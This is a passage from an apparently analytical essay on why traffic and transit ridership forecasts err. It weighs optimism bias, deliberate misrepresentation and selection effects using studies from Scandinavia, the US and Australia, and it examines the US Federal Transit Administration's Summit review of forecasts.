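Many models leave out induced demand by using a fixed trip matrix, which keeps the number of car trips between each pair of zones the same with and without the new road, so that only the choice of route can change. *Traffic Forecasts Ignoring Induced Demand* (Næss, Nicolaisen and Strand, 2012) tested the consequences for Nordhavnsvej, a planned road in a congested part of Copenhagen. The researchers had a consultancy run the same model twice, once with all the short-term responses and once with changes of route only.

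| Forecast for Nordhavnsvej | With induced traffic | Without induced traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles a day | 22,820 | 21,740 |
| Value of time savings (million kroner) | 2,749 | 4,589 |
| Net present value (million kroner) | 403 | 2,157 |
| Change in CO₂ emissions (tons) | +1,525 | −897 |

Including induced traffic raised the traffic forecast by 5% but cut the value of time savings by 40%, because the road was so close to capacity that a few more cars slowed everyone down. Existing car drivers were forecast to save 834 hours per weekday instead of 1,282, and new car drivers 37. On a planned motorway in a less congested area, induced traffic added 10–11% to the forecast but reduced time savings by only 2.7%. Both cases compare one model run with another, so they show how much omitting induced traffic matters to an appraisal but not which forecast was right.

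The Copenhagen result also complicates an argument against strategic misrepresentation. Welde and Odeck found that traffic on 25 free roads in Norway averaged 19% above forecast. They see this as evidence that planners were not misrepresenting demand, because more traffic on an uncongested road means more benefits, and a dishonest planner would have forecast more traffic. That may be right for their roads, which were mostly outside the major cities. But on a congested road, a low traffic forecast makes the project look better, so a planner who wanted the road built would have no reason to correct it.

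Planners calculate a road's benefits by comparing it with a forecast of what would happen without it. Nicolaisen and Næss (2015), in *Roads to nowhere*, checked these "do-nothing" forecasts for 35 road projects in Denmark and England that governments had abandoned, postponed or not yet opened. An earlier version of the study, *The (in)accuracy of travel demand forecasts in the case of no-build alternatives* (2013), found that traffic was on average 7% below forecast (95% confidence interval 3% to 11%).

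The likely cause is that planners often assumed traffic would grow at a fixed yearly rate however congested the roads became, when in fact some drivers give up or go elsewhere. An error of this size matters most near capacity. On a road that can carry 2,000 vehicles an hour in each lane, Nicolaisen and Næss calculate that 1,900 vehicles reduce speed by 21%, while 1,995 reduce it by 43%. Slightly overestimating traffic without a new road can therefore make future congestion look far worse and the new road far more valuable.

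The sample may exaggerate the problem, because governments may have postponed some of these roads when traffic grew slowly. Even so, the two technical errors would together overstate how much a road reduces congestion. Planners who ignore induced traffic underestimate congestion if the road is built, and planners who assume fixed growth overestimate congestion if it isn't.

### Checking the predictions

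The table shows what each explanation for overestimated demand predicts if it is the only one at work.

| | Optimism bias | Strategic misrepresentation | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail and free roads | Similar errors, unless one is less familiar | Rail worse if its sponsors compete harder for money | Rail worse if its forecasts have more influence on what gets built |
| Funding by formula or competition | Little difference | Much worse under competition | Worse under competition |
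| Rejected projects | Forecasts too high | Forecasts too high | Forecasts too low |
| Change over time | Better if forecasters learn how past forecasts turned out | Better if sponsors face more checks or penalties | Better if forecasts become more precise |
| Size of error | Largest for unfamiliar projects | Largest where the most money and prestige are at stake | Largest where forecasts are uncertain and few projects succeed |

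Optimism bias does not easily explain why rail forecasts show large shortfalls while forecasts for free roads have small average errors, since road planners are presumably as optimistic as rail planners. Deception and selection can both explain the difference. In the United States, states receive much of their road money by formula, so a forecast may have little effect on whether a particular road is built. Sponsors of new transit lines compete for federal grants, which gives them a reason to exaggerate and also gives chance errors in forecasts more influence over which lines are funded.

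Toll roads offer a closer comparison because they are physically the same as free roads, yet their traffic has mostly fallen well short of forecasts. Where a government awards the contract to the bidder who expects the most revenue, the winner may have exaggerated on purpose or made the largest honest mistake. Norway avoids such bidding. Local authorities propose toll roads, the national roads administration checks the assumptions, and a non-profit company runs the tolls. Welde and Odeck found that traffic on 25 Norwegian toll roads was on average 2.5% below forecast, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero.

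This suggests that the way governments fund roads matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of funding, because Norwegian planners used different models for toll roads and free roads, and only the free-road models had fixed trips. The growth rates they had to use for free roads were also too low, because the economy grew faster than expected.

Induced traffic is consistent with only some of the forecast errors in the National Academies' database. Traffic slightly exceeded forecasts where projects added capacity and fell short after resurfacing, which gives people little reason to drive more. But it fell just as far short on the 28 new roads, which should attract extra trips.

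Rejected projects would provide the best test, because only the selection effect predicts that their forecasts were too low. But those forecasts can't be checked, because the projects were never built. The do-nothing study doesn't solve this problem, because it counted traffic on existing roads, not the traffic that the unbuilt roads would have attracted.

Eliasson and Fosgerau propose a test that needs data only from completed projects. If selection is at work and errors simply add to true demand, the overestimate should be smaller for projects with higher true demand. In the worked example, the average forecast was 131 for a completed line with true demand of 100, and 146 for one with true demand of 140. Finding this pattern would not rule out deception, however, because the sponsor of a weak line also has to exaggerate more than the sponsor of a strong one to pass the threshold.

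US transit forecasts have become more accurate over time, but this doesn't distinguish between the explanations either. Forecasters may have learned from their mistakes, federal reviewers may have discouraged exaggeration, or better surveys and software may have reduced the random errors that selection turns into bias.

The size of the errors is more informative. In the worked example, with 24% of lines still going ahead, the random errors would need a standard deviation of about 33 instead of 20 to produce the 24.6% average shortfall of the 164 US transit projects, which is plausible. The standard deviation would have to be about 88 to produce the 51.4% shortfall of Flyvbjerg's railways, or 58 if the two successful German lines are included. Forecasts that inaccurate would be a poor guide to which lines deserved funding.

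These figures are rough, and a model with skewed errors would need less noise. Eliasson and Fosgerau conclude that selection alone can produce errors as large as those seen in practice, but they compared their results with average cost overruns of 0% to 50%, not with errors in rail ridership forecasts. Selection could plausibly explain most of the recent American shortfall. It probably explains only part of the shortfall on the early railways, where forecasts must also have been too high before anyone chose between projects.

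### The argument from persistence

Flyvbjerg infers that deception is the main cause of the errors by ruling out two other explanations. Rail forecasts stayed too high for 30 years and cost estimates stayed too low for 70, whereas errors from imperfect data and methods should fall on both sides of zero and shrink as methods improve. Optimism would explain the direction of the errors, but Flyvbjerg rejects it as the main cause because professionals who test and review each other's work should have noticed the bias after several decades. Deception would persist for as long as it was rewarded. Flyvbjerg also cites interviews with planners, which are a separate kind of evidence.

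Flyvbjerg's argument by elimination works only if he considers every explanation, and his list omits selection. Eliasson and Fosgerau show that honest errors need not average zero among completed projects. The persistence of the errors adds little to his argument, because the 13% shortfall in the worked example would recur every decade if forecasts stayed equally uncertain and the government stayed equally selective. Eliasson and Fosgerau say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

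The claim that professionals would have learned from their errors is also weaker than it seems. People learn from mistakes they hear about, but most agencies rarely compared their forecasts with actual counts. The evidence that rail forecasts failed to improve is weak too.

Flyvbjerg's later work gives optimism a larger role. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) says optimism explains more where political pressure is low and misrepresentation explains more where it is high. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that any bias in small projects comes mainly from cognitive errors, while in big strategic projects it comes mainly from politics, probably with some optimism. This split is more plausible than a single cause, but it doesn't answer the objection about selection. Big projects may also be the hardest to forecast, in which case selection would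 affect them most.

Eliasson returned to the dispute in 2024 with data on Swedish construction costs. Estimates rose by almost 60% on average between when a project first appeared in the national plan and when it was ready to start. After that, costs rose little. For 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, final costs were only 4% above the estimate at the last decision.

Eliasson explains this by "lock-in". Governments rarely cancel a project once it is in the plan, so the early estimate effectively decides what gets built. Selection would bias that estimate but not the later one, which matches the data. But the same pattern could arise because dishonest sponsors lie early, when lying helps, or because projects grew during planning, as they often did.

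Eliasson argues that the national transport agency, which prepares the plan, has no particular incentive to understate costs, because its budget doesn't depend on individual projects. He works at the agency as well as at a university, so this is partly an insider's judgement. He accepts that outside promoters do have such an incentive. He thinks it is "perhaps not even possible to know" which cause is responsible, and that the remedy either way is to cancel bad projects.

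The cause of the error matters a great deal to forecasters. Flyvbjerg suggests suing some of them and perhaps sending a few to prison. Error data could never justify that, because selection, optimism and deception can all produce the same shortfall. An agency that makes honest forecasts but builds only the most promising lines could end up with 13% fewer passengers than forecast. A second agency that builds every line would have the same shortfall if its forecasters sincerely expected 15% too many passengers, or if they knew their figures were 15% too high.

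Data on rejected lines might show the difference between the two agencies, but passenger counts could not show whether the second agency's forecasters believed their own numbers. Naess, Andersen and colleagues (2015) instead surveyed and interviewed people involved in traffic forecasting.

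## Interviews, surveys and lawsuits about why forecasts were wrong

Scandinavian forecasters seldom name deliberate manipulation as a main cause of wrong forecasts, but many report pressure from clients or superiors. *Forecasting inaccuracies* (Næss, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) uses questionnaires collected in 2010 from 453 people in Denmark, Norway and Sweden who made or used traffic forecasts. It focuses on the 92 who built travel models or produced forecasts themselves.

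| Statement | Agree fully or partly (%) | Disagree fully or partly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts are inaccurate mainly because nobody can predict the future precisely | 53 | 22 |
| Deliberate manipulation is a main cause of inaccuracy | 14 | 42 |
| Forecasts often serve to justify projects that politicians have already decided to build | 48 | 32 |
| Forecasters are under pressure to produce results that suit their clients or superiors | 41 | 32 |
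| Rail promoters have to supply optimistic forecasts, because cost-benefit analysis undervalues rail | 34 | 20 |

The other respondents were neutral, didn't know or gave no answer.

The 14% amounts to 13 people. The true share who have seen manipulation may be higher, because people tend to underreport conduct that reflects badly on them or their profession. But a respondent could also agree based only on rumour. The researchers emailed organisations and asked them to forward the invitation to suitable staff, so people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

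The statements about pressure, earlier decisions and rail promoters cover whether these things happen, not whether they make forecasts wrong. A forecaster can feel pressure and resist it, so the 41% is good evidence that pressure is common among these forecasters, but not that 41% of them have seen a distorted forecast.

Only 22% of respondents agreed that forecasts are wrong mainly because they are too optimistic about the project. This is weak evidence against optimism bias, because people rarely notice the bias in themselves, just as the estate agents denied that the listing price had influenced them. 28% blamed forecasters for accepting unrealistic assumptions from clients. A client who supplies such assumptions might be optimistic or dishonest, and the forecaster might not know which.

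Næss and colleagues also interviewed 16 people, nearly all from Danish institutions. A model developer said politicians very often choose the forecast that leads to the decision they already prefer. If a ministry has three honest forecasts and publishes the highest, the public sees an inflated number even though no forecaster has lied. A member of the Danish parliament thought some politicians avoid asking about a forecast's assumptions because they would then have to choose between conflicting goals.

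Of 145 Scandinavian politicians in the survey, 82% considered traffic forecasts important in negotiations for state funding. Næss and colleagues conclude that political causes of bias "cannot be ruled out", which is as much as the answers support. They don't claim that deception is the only or dominant cause.

### Causes that managers and planners gave

Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked about particular projects instead of forecasting in general, and gathered stated causes of inaccuracy for 234 of them, including some for which they had no figures on the size of the error. For railways, "deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common stated cause, after uncertainty about trip distribution. Næss, Flyvbjerg and Buhl report in *Geographical bias in traffic forecasts?* that slanting was cited for 25% of the 26 rail projects and none of the 208 road projects.

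That is about six or seven railways. The contrast with roads is striking, but it is unclear who made some of the statements. *Geographical bias in traffic forecasts?* attributes them to the planners, whereas the original study says that only some came from project managers. For the other projects, the data mix managers' statements with researchers' explanations, and the two cannot be separated. If a researcher inferred slanting from a large shortfall, using that inference to explain the shortfall would be circular.

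Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn that what people say they do often differs from what they do. A manager might blame the data to hide deception, or blame an ordinary mistake on a predecessor's dishonesty.

In a 2004 study for the British government, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI interviewed public officials, planners and consultants who had worked on large transport projects. *Truth and Lies About Megaprojects* (Flyvbjerg 2007) quotes several of them. A local transport planner said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", but found it hard to tell politicians that the budget was too low, because high costs reduced the chance of national funding. Another interviewee said that getting a project approved was "all about passing the test" and that promoters therefore concentrated on showing the project at its best.

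Flyvbjerg concludes that this study and earlier American work disprove the idea that honest error or optimism causes the bias when political pressure is high. The quotations do not support so strong a conclusion. The planner who describes withholding a cost estimate is describing deception about costs, not about demand. The remark about passing the test describes a motive for exaggeration and could equally refer to selective emphasis. Næss and colleagues also object that neither Flyvbjerg's interviews nor the older American ones show how representative the statements are. We can therefore learn from a few candid planners that distortion happens, but not how often.

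### Forecasters told to change their numbers

Martin Wachs, a planning scholar who wrote about the ethics of forecasting around 1990, conducted the older American interviews. Lave (1991) quotes some of his findings in *Playing the Rail Transit Forecasting Game*. Consultants admitted to Wachs that "success in the consulting business requires the forecaster to adjust results" to the client's wishes. One defended himself by saying he was at least less dishonest than some of his rivals.

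Wachs also knew of at least five people who had been fired and blacklisted from urban planning. Some had objected when told to "revise" a forecast to suit a client or supervisor. Others had told newspapers that a forecast had been distorted for political reasons.

The consultants' admissions are valuable because they were against their own interest. The five dismissals are less certain because Wachs was reporting what had happened to other people, whose employers might have given different reasons. There is also no count of forecasters who refused such instructions and kept their jobs, or who complied and said nothing.

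Evidence of what an agency knew when it published a forecast can be stronger than later recollections. In *Deception in Dallas* (1990), the Harvard economist John Kain describes how Dallas Area Rapid Transit used clearly unrealistic land-use forecasts and optimistic ridership forecasts to campaign for a 91-mile rail system. Other analyses at the time indicated that the $2.6 billion system would carry only slightly more riders than the existing bus system would without improvements.

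According to Kain, the agency tried to conceal this result. After a citizens' group got it released, the agency tried to mislead voters about what it meant and published cost-effectiveness figures that still used the earlier, incorrect ridership forecasts. Optimism can hardly explain this, because the agency already had the unfavourable result. The voters did not approve the system.

Kain added that similar abuses were "commonplace" in virtually every metropolitan area, but acknowledged that his findings concerned only Dallas. The Dallas case is strong evidence that one agency deceived the public. Kain based the broader claim on his considerable knowledge of the field and did not measure how common the abuses were.

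Honest forecasts can also mislead the public. Lave recounts that planners in Portland, Oregon, first predicted that the city's light rail would have 42,400 daily riders in 1990. Closer to the opening, they predicted 17,000 for the first year. Ridership beat the second forecast by 3,000, and local media reported a success. The planners may have sincerely believed the second forecast, but it replaced the figure that had helped win support for the line.

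Some people in the industry doubted that better numbers would have changed such decisions. A reply to the 1990 federal study, printed in TR News, quotes a speaker at an industry meeting who asked whether Portland's officials would have voted differently had they expected the line to cost $210 million instead of $172 million. The speaker was talking about costs and had no evidence of how anyone would have voted. If he was right, a dishonest forecast would not have been needed to win the vote.

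### Why forecasters go along

Some forecasters believe their work makes little difference, and this belief may cause bias. Brinkman (2003), in *The Ethical Challenges and Professional Responses of Travel Demand Forecasters*, interviewed 29 forecasters in the United States and Canada. Those most likely to introduce bias, or to let others misuse their work, assumed their analyses had little or no effect on policy.

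Brinkman describes two responses to that assumption. Disillusioned forecasters felt pushed aside and wanted to avoid facing how little they mattered, while complacent ones were untroubled and wanted to avoid the possibility that they did matter. Both defined their jobs narrowly and relied on evasion and excuses. Brinkman concludes that the bias seems to be an unintentional by-product of these attitudes, not mainly the result of corruption.

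This explanation is plausible for a modeler who uses the client's population figures and considers them someone else's responsibility. But Brinkman set out to develop alternatives to the corruption explanation, the interviewees had reason to prefer an account in which nobody meant harm, and the sample was not random. The findings show how an honest person might come to tolerate a biased forecast, but they cannot show that corruption is rare.

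The most recent interviews focus on what forecasters think a forecast is for. Voulgaris (2017), in *Crystal Balls and Black Boxes*, interviewed 13 people from transit agencies, consulting firms and the federal government, with more than 300 years of combined experience. Voulgaris (2020), in *What Is a Forecast for?*, reports on what are apparently the same 13 interviews, so the two works should count as one sample. Each of the 82 projects in the main federal grant programme that opened between 1976 and 2016 had some involvement from at least one interviewee.

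Interviewees said the perceived purpose of forecasts changed over time. At first, forecasts were mainly used to promote projects. A consultant recalled that early clients already knew they wanted a light rail line and treated the federal application as "a hoop to jump through". Later, agencies saw forecasts as entries in a competition that should have the same rules for everyone. More recently, local officials have also used them to decide what to build.

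Competition can encourage exaggeration even among people who would prefer to be honest. Voulgaris compares this competition to a trade in which two people exchange closed bags and each can cheat by handing over an empty one. Suppose two equally good projects compete for one grant. Each has a 50% chance if both sponsors are honest or both exaggerate equally, but if only one exaggerates, that sponsor wins. Exaggerating therefore improves a sponsor's chances whatever the other does, as long as nobody checks or punishes it. When both exaggerate, neither gains and the government gets worse information.

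Several interviewees described pressure from clients. One said that some clients wanted a forecast "high enough to justify the project" they had already chosen. Another said that a consultant known for killing projects will never get work. But consultants also described resisting this pressure. One told a project's steering committee to expect no more than 400 or 500 riders when it was hoping for thousands. Another, who joined a project after the city had ordered the rail cars, found that the line ran east–west while travel was growing north–south. The project collapsed, and the city blamed the consultant.

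These stories are credible but probably flattering, since the people telling them are the ones who behaved well. The sample also leaned towards people in good standing. Voulgaris invited 19 people and interviewed 13, recruiting three directly and ten through referrals. Forecasters who had lost their jobs over a forecast, like those Wachs knew, would be hard to find that way. Interviewees could veto quotations, although Voulgaris replaced these with similar remarks from others. Some interviewees were recalling events of the 1980s in 2016.

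The American studies are not fully independent of each other. Wachs chaired Brinkman's dissertation committee and sat on Voulgaris's. This makes it less surprising that the three researchers asked similar questions, though Brinkman reached a different conclusion about motive.

Voulgaris concludes from the interviews that forecasts deserve suspicion if users can't easily find out their main inputs and assumptions, if the forecaster's task is to justify a decision already made, or if an unfavourable result would take away the client's power to decide. The last condition applies to a city that needs a federal grant, because a low forecast can end the project even if the city still wants it. Users can check for these conditions without establishing whether a particular forecaster is honest.

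### Looking for mistakes in one direction

Forecasters look for a mistake when a forecast is surprisingly low, but Voulgaris notes that they might simply accept the good news when it is surprisingly high. This habit, which many careful people would recognise, falls between an honest mistake and a lie. One interviewee said that nearly every new run of the model revealed an earlier error or omission, but that under time pressure "you may not focus on them unless you're running into issues". The same person insisted that nobody should adjust a model just to raise ridership.

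Suppose 10,000 people a day will ride a new line, and the model contains one hidden mistake that is equally likely to lower or raise the forecast by 2,000. Suppose also that the forecaster looks for the mistake only when the forecast is disappointing, and always finds it.

| Effect of the mistake | First forecast | Does the forecaster look for it? | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the forecast | 8,000 | Yes | 10,000 |
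| Raises the forecast | 12,000 | No | 12,000 |
| Average | 10,000 | | 11,000 |

The first forecasts were right on average, but the final ones were 10% too high. Every correction was justified, and the typical error fell from 2,000 riders to 1,000. A reviewer who checked each correction would find nothing wrong, because the bias comes from the mistakes that nobody looked for.

If the errors instead follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the forecaster corrects a share $p$ of those that lower the forecast, then

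$$\text{average overestimate} = \frac{p\,\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,p\,\sigma$$

If forecast errors have a standard deviation of 20% of true ridership, correcting every low forecast makes forecasts 8% too high on average, and correcting half of the low ones makes the average 4% too high. Correcting only low forecasts could therefore explain much of the 8% average shortfall in the federal study of 2020, but not the errors for the railways Flyvbjerg studied. Those forecasts were 106% too high, which would require a standard deviation of more than two and a half times true ridership.

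The bias can grow when forecasters revise assumptions as well as correcting mistakes. Lave imagines an idealistic planner who thinks a ridership forecast looks too low. The planner decides that the assumed growth in household income was probably too high, lowers it by 20% and finds the new result much more reasonable. The lower figure may be defensible, but the planner chose it after seeing the result and would not have questioned the original figure if ridership had looked high enough.

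Lave also describes a deliberate version, which one experienced forecaster called "compound optimism". It consists of setting each of several uncertain parameters at the favourable end of its plausible range. If each of three independent parameters has a one-in-ten chance of turning out that well, the chance that all three will is one in a thousand. The finished forecast may look the same whether the forecaster planned this or arrived at it through a series of sincere revisions.

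Deception therefore seems to be an occasional cause of wrong forecasts, and probably a more frequent one for rail lines that compete for grants. The concealment in Dallas and the admissions to Wachs are hard to explain otherwise. But nobody has interviewed a random sample of forecasters, and much of the testimony is about other people's conduct, so the share of forecasts that were deliberately distorted is unknown. There is better evidence of pressure on forecasters, which can bias a forecast just by determining which results get rechecked.

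### Suing the forecasters

Lave wanted consultants to return their fees if a forecast was wrong by more than a set percentage. Investors in Brisbane's Clem7 toll tunnel sought far more than the return of fees. The tunnel opened in 2010 with traffic far below forecast, and its operator, RiverCity Motorway, went into receivership the following year. Investors who had bought into the company in 2006 brought a class action against AECOM Australia, the engineering firm that prepared the traffic forecasts in the offer document. They alleged that the forecasts were misleading and lacked reasonable grounds.

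AECOM settled with the operator's receivers in 2015 and with the investors, for A$121 million, in 2016. The court approved the investors' settlement but never ruled on whether the forecasts were misleading. A firm may settle because it expects to lose or because a long trial would be expensive and risky, so the payment is poor evidence of what AECOM's forecasters believed.

Even a judgment for the investors might not have settled whether anyone had lied. Under Australian law, a statement about the future can be misleading if the person making it had no reasonable grounds for it, even if they sincerely believed it. The investors could therefore have won by showing that the forecasting was careless.

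## Before-and-after evidence on opening models to scrutiny

In a lawsuit like the one over the Clem7 tunnel, experts examine a forecast after investors have lost their money. The US Federal Transit Administration found, largely by accident, a way to examine travel models before it awarded grants. In the early 2000s it introduced software called Summit to calculate how much time new transit lines would save. Summit also produced detailed reports on each forecast, which exposed previously unnoticed errors.

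### What Summit revealed

Until 2001, the agency measured a proposed line's benefits mainly by how many new riders it would attract. This undervalued lines that mostly help existing passengers. For example, New York's planned Second Avenue Subway was meant to relieve an overcrowded line, and only about 2% of its expected riders were new to transit, according to the Transportation Department inspector general's testimony to Congress, *The Rating and Evaluation of New Starts Transit Systems* (Mead, 2004).

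The agency therefore adopted a measure based on travel time. It wanted to include time saved by motorists on less crowded roads, but left this out because it couldn't forecast road speeds reliably. For transit riders, a common simplified formula for the time saved on trips from zone $i$ to zone $j$ is

$$B_{ij} = s_{ij}\left(R_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{2}N_{ij}\right)$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the time saved per trip, $R_{ij}$ the number of trips by existing riders and $N_{ij}$ the number by new ones. New riders count for half because some would switch to transit for a small saving, while others would switch only for nearly the full amount.

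The calculation compares model runs with and without the new line for every pair of zones. Summit, which Voulgaris dates to 2003, made this comparison using output from each region's own travel model.

Suppose a model predicts that a new line from a city's northern suburbs to its centre will attract 4,000 new transit riders. The total looks plausible, but the breakdown shows that 2,000 of them live in the southern suburbs, which the line doesn't serve. A reviewer who saw this breakdown would suspect a mistake, such as a southern bus route that the modeller had entered as faster in the run with the new line than in the run without it.

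According to the Federal Transit Administration, Summit helped its reviewers find mistakes in the modelled networks, poor calibration and illogical model features. Ridership forecasts had not previously received this kind of review. By 1989 Congress had authorised independent consultants to monitor the budgets and schedules of federally funded projects, but their work did not cover ridership. Voulgaris attributes this omission partly to how hard it is for outsiders to audit such complex forecasts.

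A federal employee told Voulgaris that Summit's reports were like "shining a light into a really dark box". A consultant said forecasters had previously been "lost and swimming in too many numbers", and called some of the modelling practices Summit exposed "almost criminal or fraudulent". The two worked on opposite sides of the review, and the consultant was criticising their own profession, so this is good evidence that the models had serious faults. But neither Voulgaris nor the agency lists the faults or calculates how much correcting them changed any forecast.

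The reviewers could also act on what they found. In its annual report for fiscal year 2005, the agency left eight projects without a cost-effectiveness rating because it doubted their ridership forecasts, according to Mead. Sponsors therefore had a strong reason to fix faults in their models, even those that raised forecasts in their favor and that they might otherwise have left alone.

Congress ended the time-savings measure in 2012 and required a return to simpler ridership figures. People in the industry had found the measure too complicated, and one transit manager told Voulgaris he never really understood it, even after economists explained it. A consultant had also found that projects that did well on the old measure generally did well on the new one. Summit fell out of use, but one of the consultants thought the improvements to forecasting had lasted.

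### Accuracy before and after

Voulgaris compares the first ten federally funded lines with 15 rail projects completed between 2008 and 2011, and reports that the average error fell from 65% to 48%. None of the first ten lines exceeded its forecast, but four of the 15 later ones did.

The 65% is the amount by which ridership fell short of forecast, although Voulgaris describes it as an overestimate. If the 48% is also a shortfall, average ridership rose from 35% to 52% of forecast. If the 48% is an overestimate relative to actual ridership, the later lines reached about two thirds of their forecasts, a much larger improvement. Voulgaris also cites a 2016 paper by David Schmitt, who found significantly better accuracy for projects that opened after 2007, the year when the first lines with forecasts completed after Summit's introduction began to open.

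The choice of forecast matters even more. The Federal Transit Administration lists 11 rail lines that opened between 2008 and 2011. The table compares them with the projects in the agency's 2007 study. Those projects opened between 2003 and 2007, and most of their forecasts predate Summit. All the ridership counts are from soon after opening and don't allow for later growth.

| Group | Average share of horizon-year forecast reached | Average share of opening-year forecast reached |
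|---|---|---|
| Projects in the 2007 study | 59% | No forecasts available |
| Rail lines opened 2008–2011 | 60% | 100% |
| All projects in the 2020 study | 56% | 92% |

The opening-year results are impressive, but there is no earlier set of American opening-year forecasts to compare them with. The horizon-year results show essentially no change. This weakens the claim that inspection improved accuracy, because the agency used the horizon-year forecasts for its ratings and admits that it did not give the opening-year forecasts the same scrutiny.

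There are two reasons not to conclude that inspection failed. The same travel model normally produces both the opening-year and horizon-year forecasts, so correcting a fault can improve the opening-year forecast even if reviewers were concentrating on the horizon year. Horizon-year forecasts also depend on population, jobs and transport networks many years ahead, which inspecting a model cannot make predictable.

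The largest measured improvement in forecast accuracy came between the 1990 and 2003 federal studies. The 2003 study covered only lines that opened by 2002, so Summit could not have produced that improvement. It may have come from experience and ordinary review.

The forecasts also can't be neatly divided into those made before Summit and those made after. Ten of the 29 projects in the 2020 study already appear in Mead's April 2004 list of projects in engineering or design or awaiting a grant. Their sponsors had started planning with older models, and some presumably corrected those models partway through.

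### Other reforms in the same years

The agency and Congress changed much else at about the same time:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2001 | Time savings become the main measure of benefits, and large grants require a before-and-after study |
| 2003 | Summit is introduced |
| 2005 | Congress writes before-and-after studies into law and makes forecast reliability a rating criterion |
| About 2005 | Sponsors have to survey riders on board |
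| 2007 | The agency publishes its contractor assessment report |
| 2012 | Congress ends the time-savings measure |
| 2013 | STOPS is released |

The 2020 study includes only 27 forecasts, and many reforms overlapped, so nobody can separate the reforms' effects statistically. But the timing of some reforms rules them out as major causes.

#### Before-and-after studies

For a before-and-after study, the sponsor has to archive its forecasts. After the line opens, the sponsor surveys passengers and sorts the forecast and actual trips by origin, destination, purpose, time of day and type of rider, which can reveal errors that cancelled out in the total. The Federal Transit Administration publishes summaries and reports to Congress every year. It encourages studies of smaller projects but doesn't require them.

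These studies probably came too late for the forecasters behind the 2020 results to learn much from them. Forecasters typically made the opening-year forecasts five to ten years ahead, and the last lines opened in 2015, so most of the forecasts existed by about 2010. A study of a line that opened in 2008 would have appeared at about that time. Forecasters may still have been more careful because they knew someone would eventually check their forecasts, but there is no direct evidence of this.

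#### Scoring the forecasting firms

Congress also wanted to expose inaccurate forecasting firms. From 2005, it required a yearly report comparing each contractor's cost and ridership estimates with later estimates and actual results. The Federal Transit Administration's *Contractor Performance Assessment Report* (2007) covers six projects, none of which had opened, so it identifies who made the forecasts but does not compare them with actual results. AECOM Consulting had made or supported the ridership forecasts for three of the four larger projects. With so few projects, comparing one firm's accuracy with another's would have taken many years.

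The agency warned that the scoring might backfire. Ratings depended on the horizon-year forecast, while the contractor's score would depend on the opening-year forecast. Contractors and sponsors therefore had an incentive to make the horizon-year forecast high and the opening-year forecast low. A low opening-year forecast would also make it easier to announce a success.

| Project | Opening-year forecast | Forecast for 2030 | Implied growth per year | Actual ridership |
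|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hudson River rail tunnel, New Jersey | 230,290 (2015) | 268,423 | 1.0% | None (cancelled) |
| Central Corridor, Minneapolis–St Paul | 34,300 (2014) | 43,300 | 1.5% | 40,400 |
| Mid-Jordan line, Salt Lake City | 5,303 (2010) | 9,469 | 2.9% | 7,400 |
| Commuter rail, Orlando | 3,619 (2009) | 10,676 | 5.3% | 3,200 |

Orlando's forecast made the agency suspicious because the consultant appeared to have lowered the opening-year figure by a further 55%, after already allowing for a smaller population and fewer jobs. Without that reduction, the opening-year forecast would have been about 8,000. Some of the predicted growth to 2030 was legitimate, because a second section was due to open in 2013.

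The first section opened in 2014, five years late. By then the sponsor had a new opening-year forecast of 4,300, and actual ridership was 26% below it. If the older forecast, which the agency had distrusted, also covered only the first section, ridership was just 12% below it. An unjustified adjustment can make a forecast more accurate by chance.

If low opening-year forecasts were common, that could explain why the lines in the 2020 study did so well against their opening-year forecasts but fell far short of their horizon-year forecasts. Two of the three completed lines in the table beat their opening-year forecasts, but three lines are too few to tell whether forecasters were deliberately cautious. If an accuracy score covers only some of a sponsor's forecasts, the sponsor has a reason to confine its optimism to the others.

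#### Surveys and a standard model

The rider surveys let reviewers compare a model's estimates with data on actual ridership. If a model puts 5,000 commuters on a bus route where the survey shows 2,000, its forecast for the rail line that replaces the route will probably also be wrong. Planners cut the Portland streetcar forecast by more than half after a survey of existing riders. This is the clearest example of an outside check improving a particular forecast, although it is only one line.

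STOPS uses the results of the before-and-after studies more directly. The Federal Transit Administration calibrated the software on completed projects around the country, so a city planning its first rail line can benefit from experience elsewhere. The agency says STOPS eliminates large methodological errors by standardising the procedure.

As of 2023, the agency had not tested that claim on lines it had not used for calibration. A disadvantage of standardisation is that a fault in STOPS could affect most applications for federal grants at once, whereas a fault in one region's model affects only that region's forecasts.

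### Easier projects and an interested judge

Accuracy could also have improved because the projects became easier to forecast. The average line in the 1990 study carried about 118,000 riders a day, compared with fewer than 13,000 in the 2020 study. Smaller lines are not necessarily easier to forecast, but few of the later projects resembled Washington's original metro, where planners had to predict how an entire network would change regional travel.

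By another measure, the projects became harder to forecast. Nine of the 29 projects in the 2020 study were the first of their kind in their region, compared with two of the 21 in the 2007 study. This may not matter much, since *Trust in forecasts?* found no significant relationship between forecast accuracy and local experience.

That study relates the accuracy of forecasts for 67 federally funded projects, completed between 1983 and 2012, to four kinds of characteristics: the time between forecast and count, local experience, the project's physical features, and its finances. Accuracy had a significant relationship with construction time, but not with planning time or the federal share of the cost. The finding on federal share doesn't support the idea that sponsors exaggerate more when the federal government pays a larger share.

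None of these characteristics is a federal policy, so the regressions can't show whether Summit or any other reform worked. In the dissertation behind this research, Voulgaris attributes part of the improvement to shorter construction times and part to a change in the purpose of forecasts that interviewees described. Shorter construction times may mean the projects were simpler, which would support the idea that forecasting became easier.

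The Federal Transit Administration gives a more favourable account of its own policies, stating that reviews using Summit led to "documented improvement in forecasting accuracy". But the agency developed Summit, reviewed the forecasts and evaluated the results in its own study. It also changed the standard to one it knew would be easier to meet.

The larger database of Hoque and colleagues does indicate that forecasts improved somewhat. But they compare forecasts made before and after 2000, three years before Summit, so their finding cannot show which reform caused the improvement.

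Inspection with Summit very probably removed real errors from travel models, and this very likely affected their accuracy, but the size of the effect is unknown. A better test would have kept a copy of each model from before the review, corrected one fault at a time and recorded how the forecast changed. After the line opened, researchers could have compared the forecasts from both versions with actual ridership.

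### Toll-road forecasts ordered by lenders

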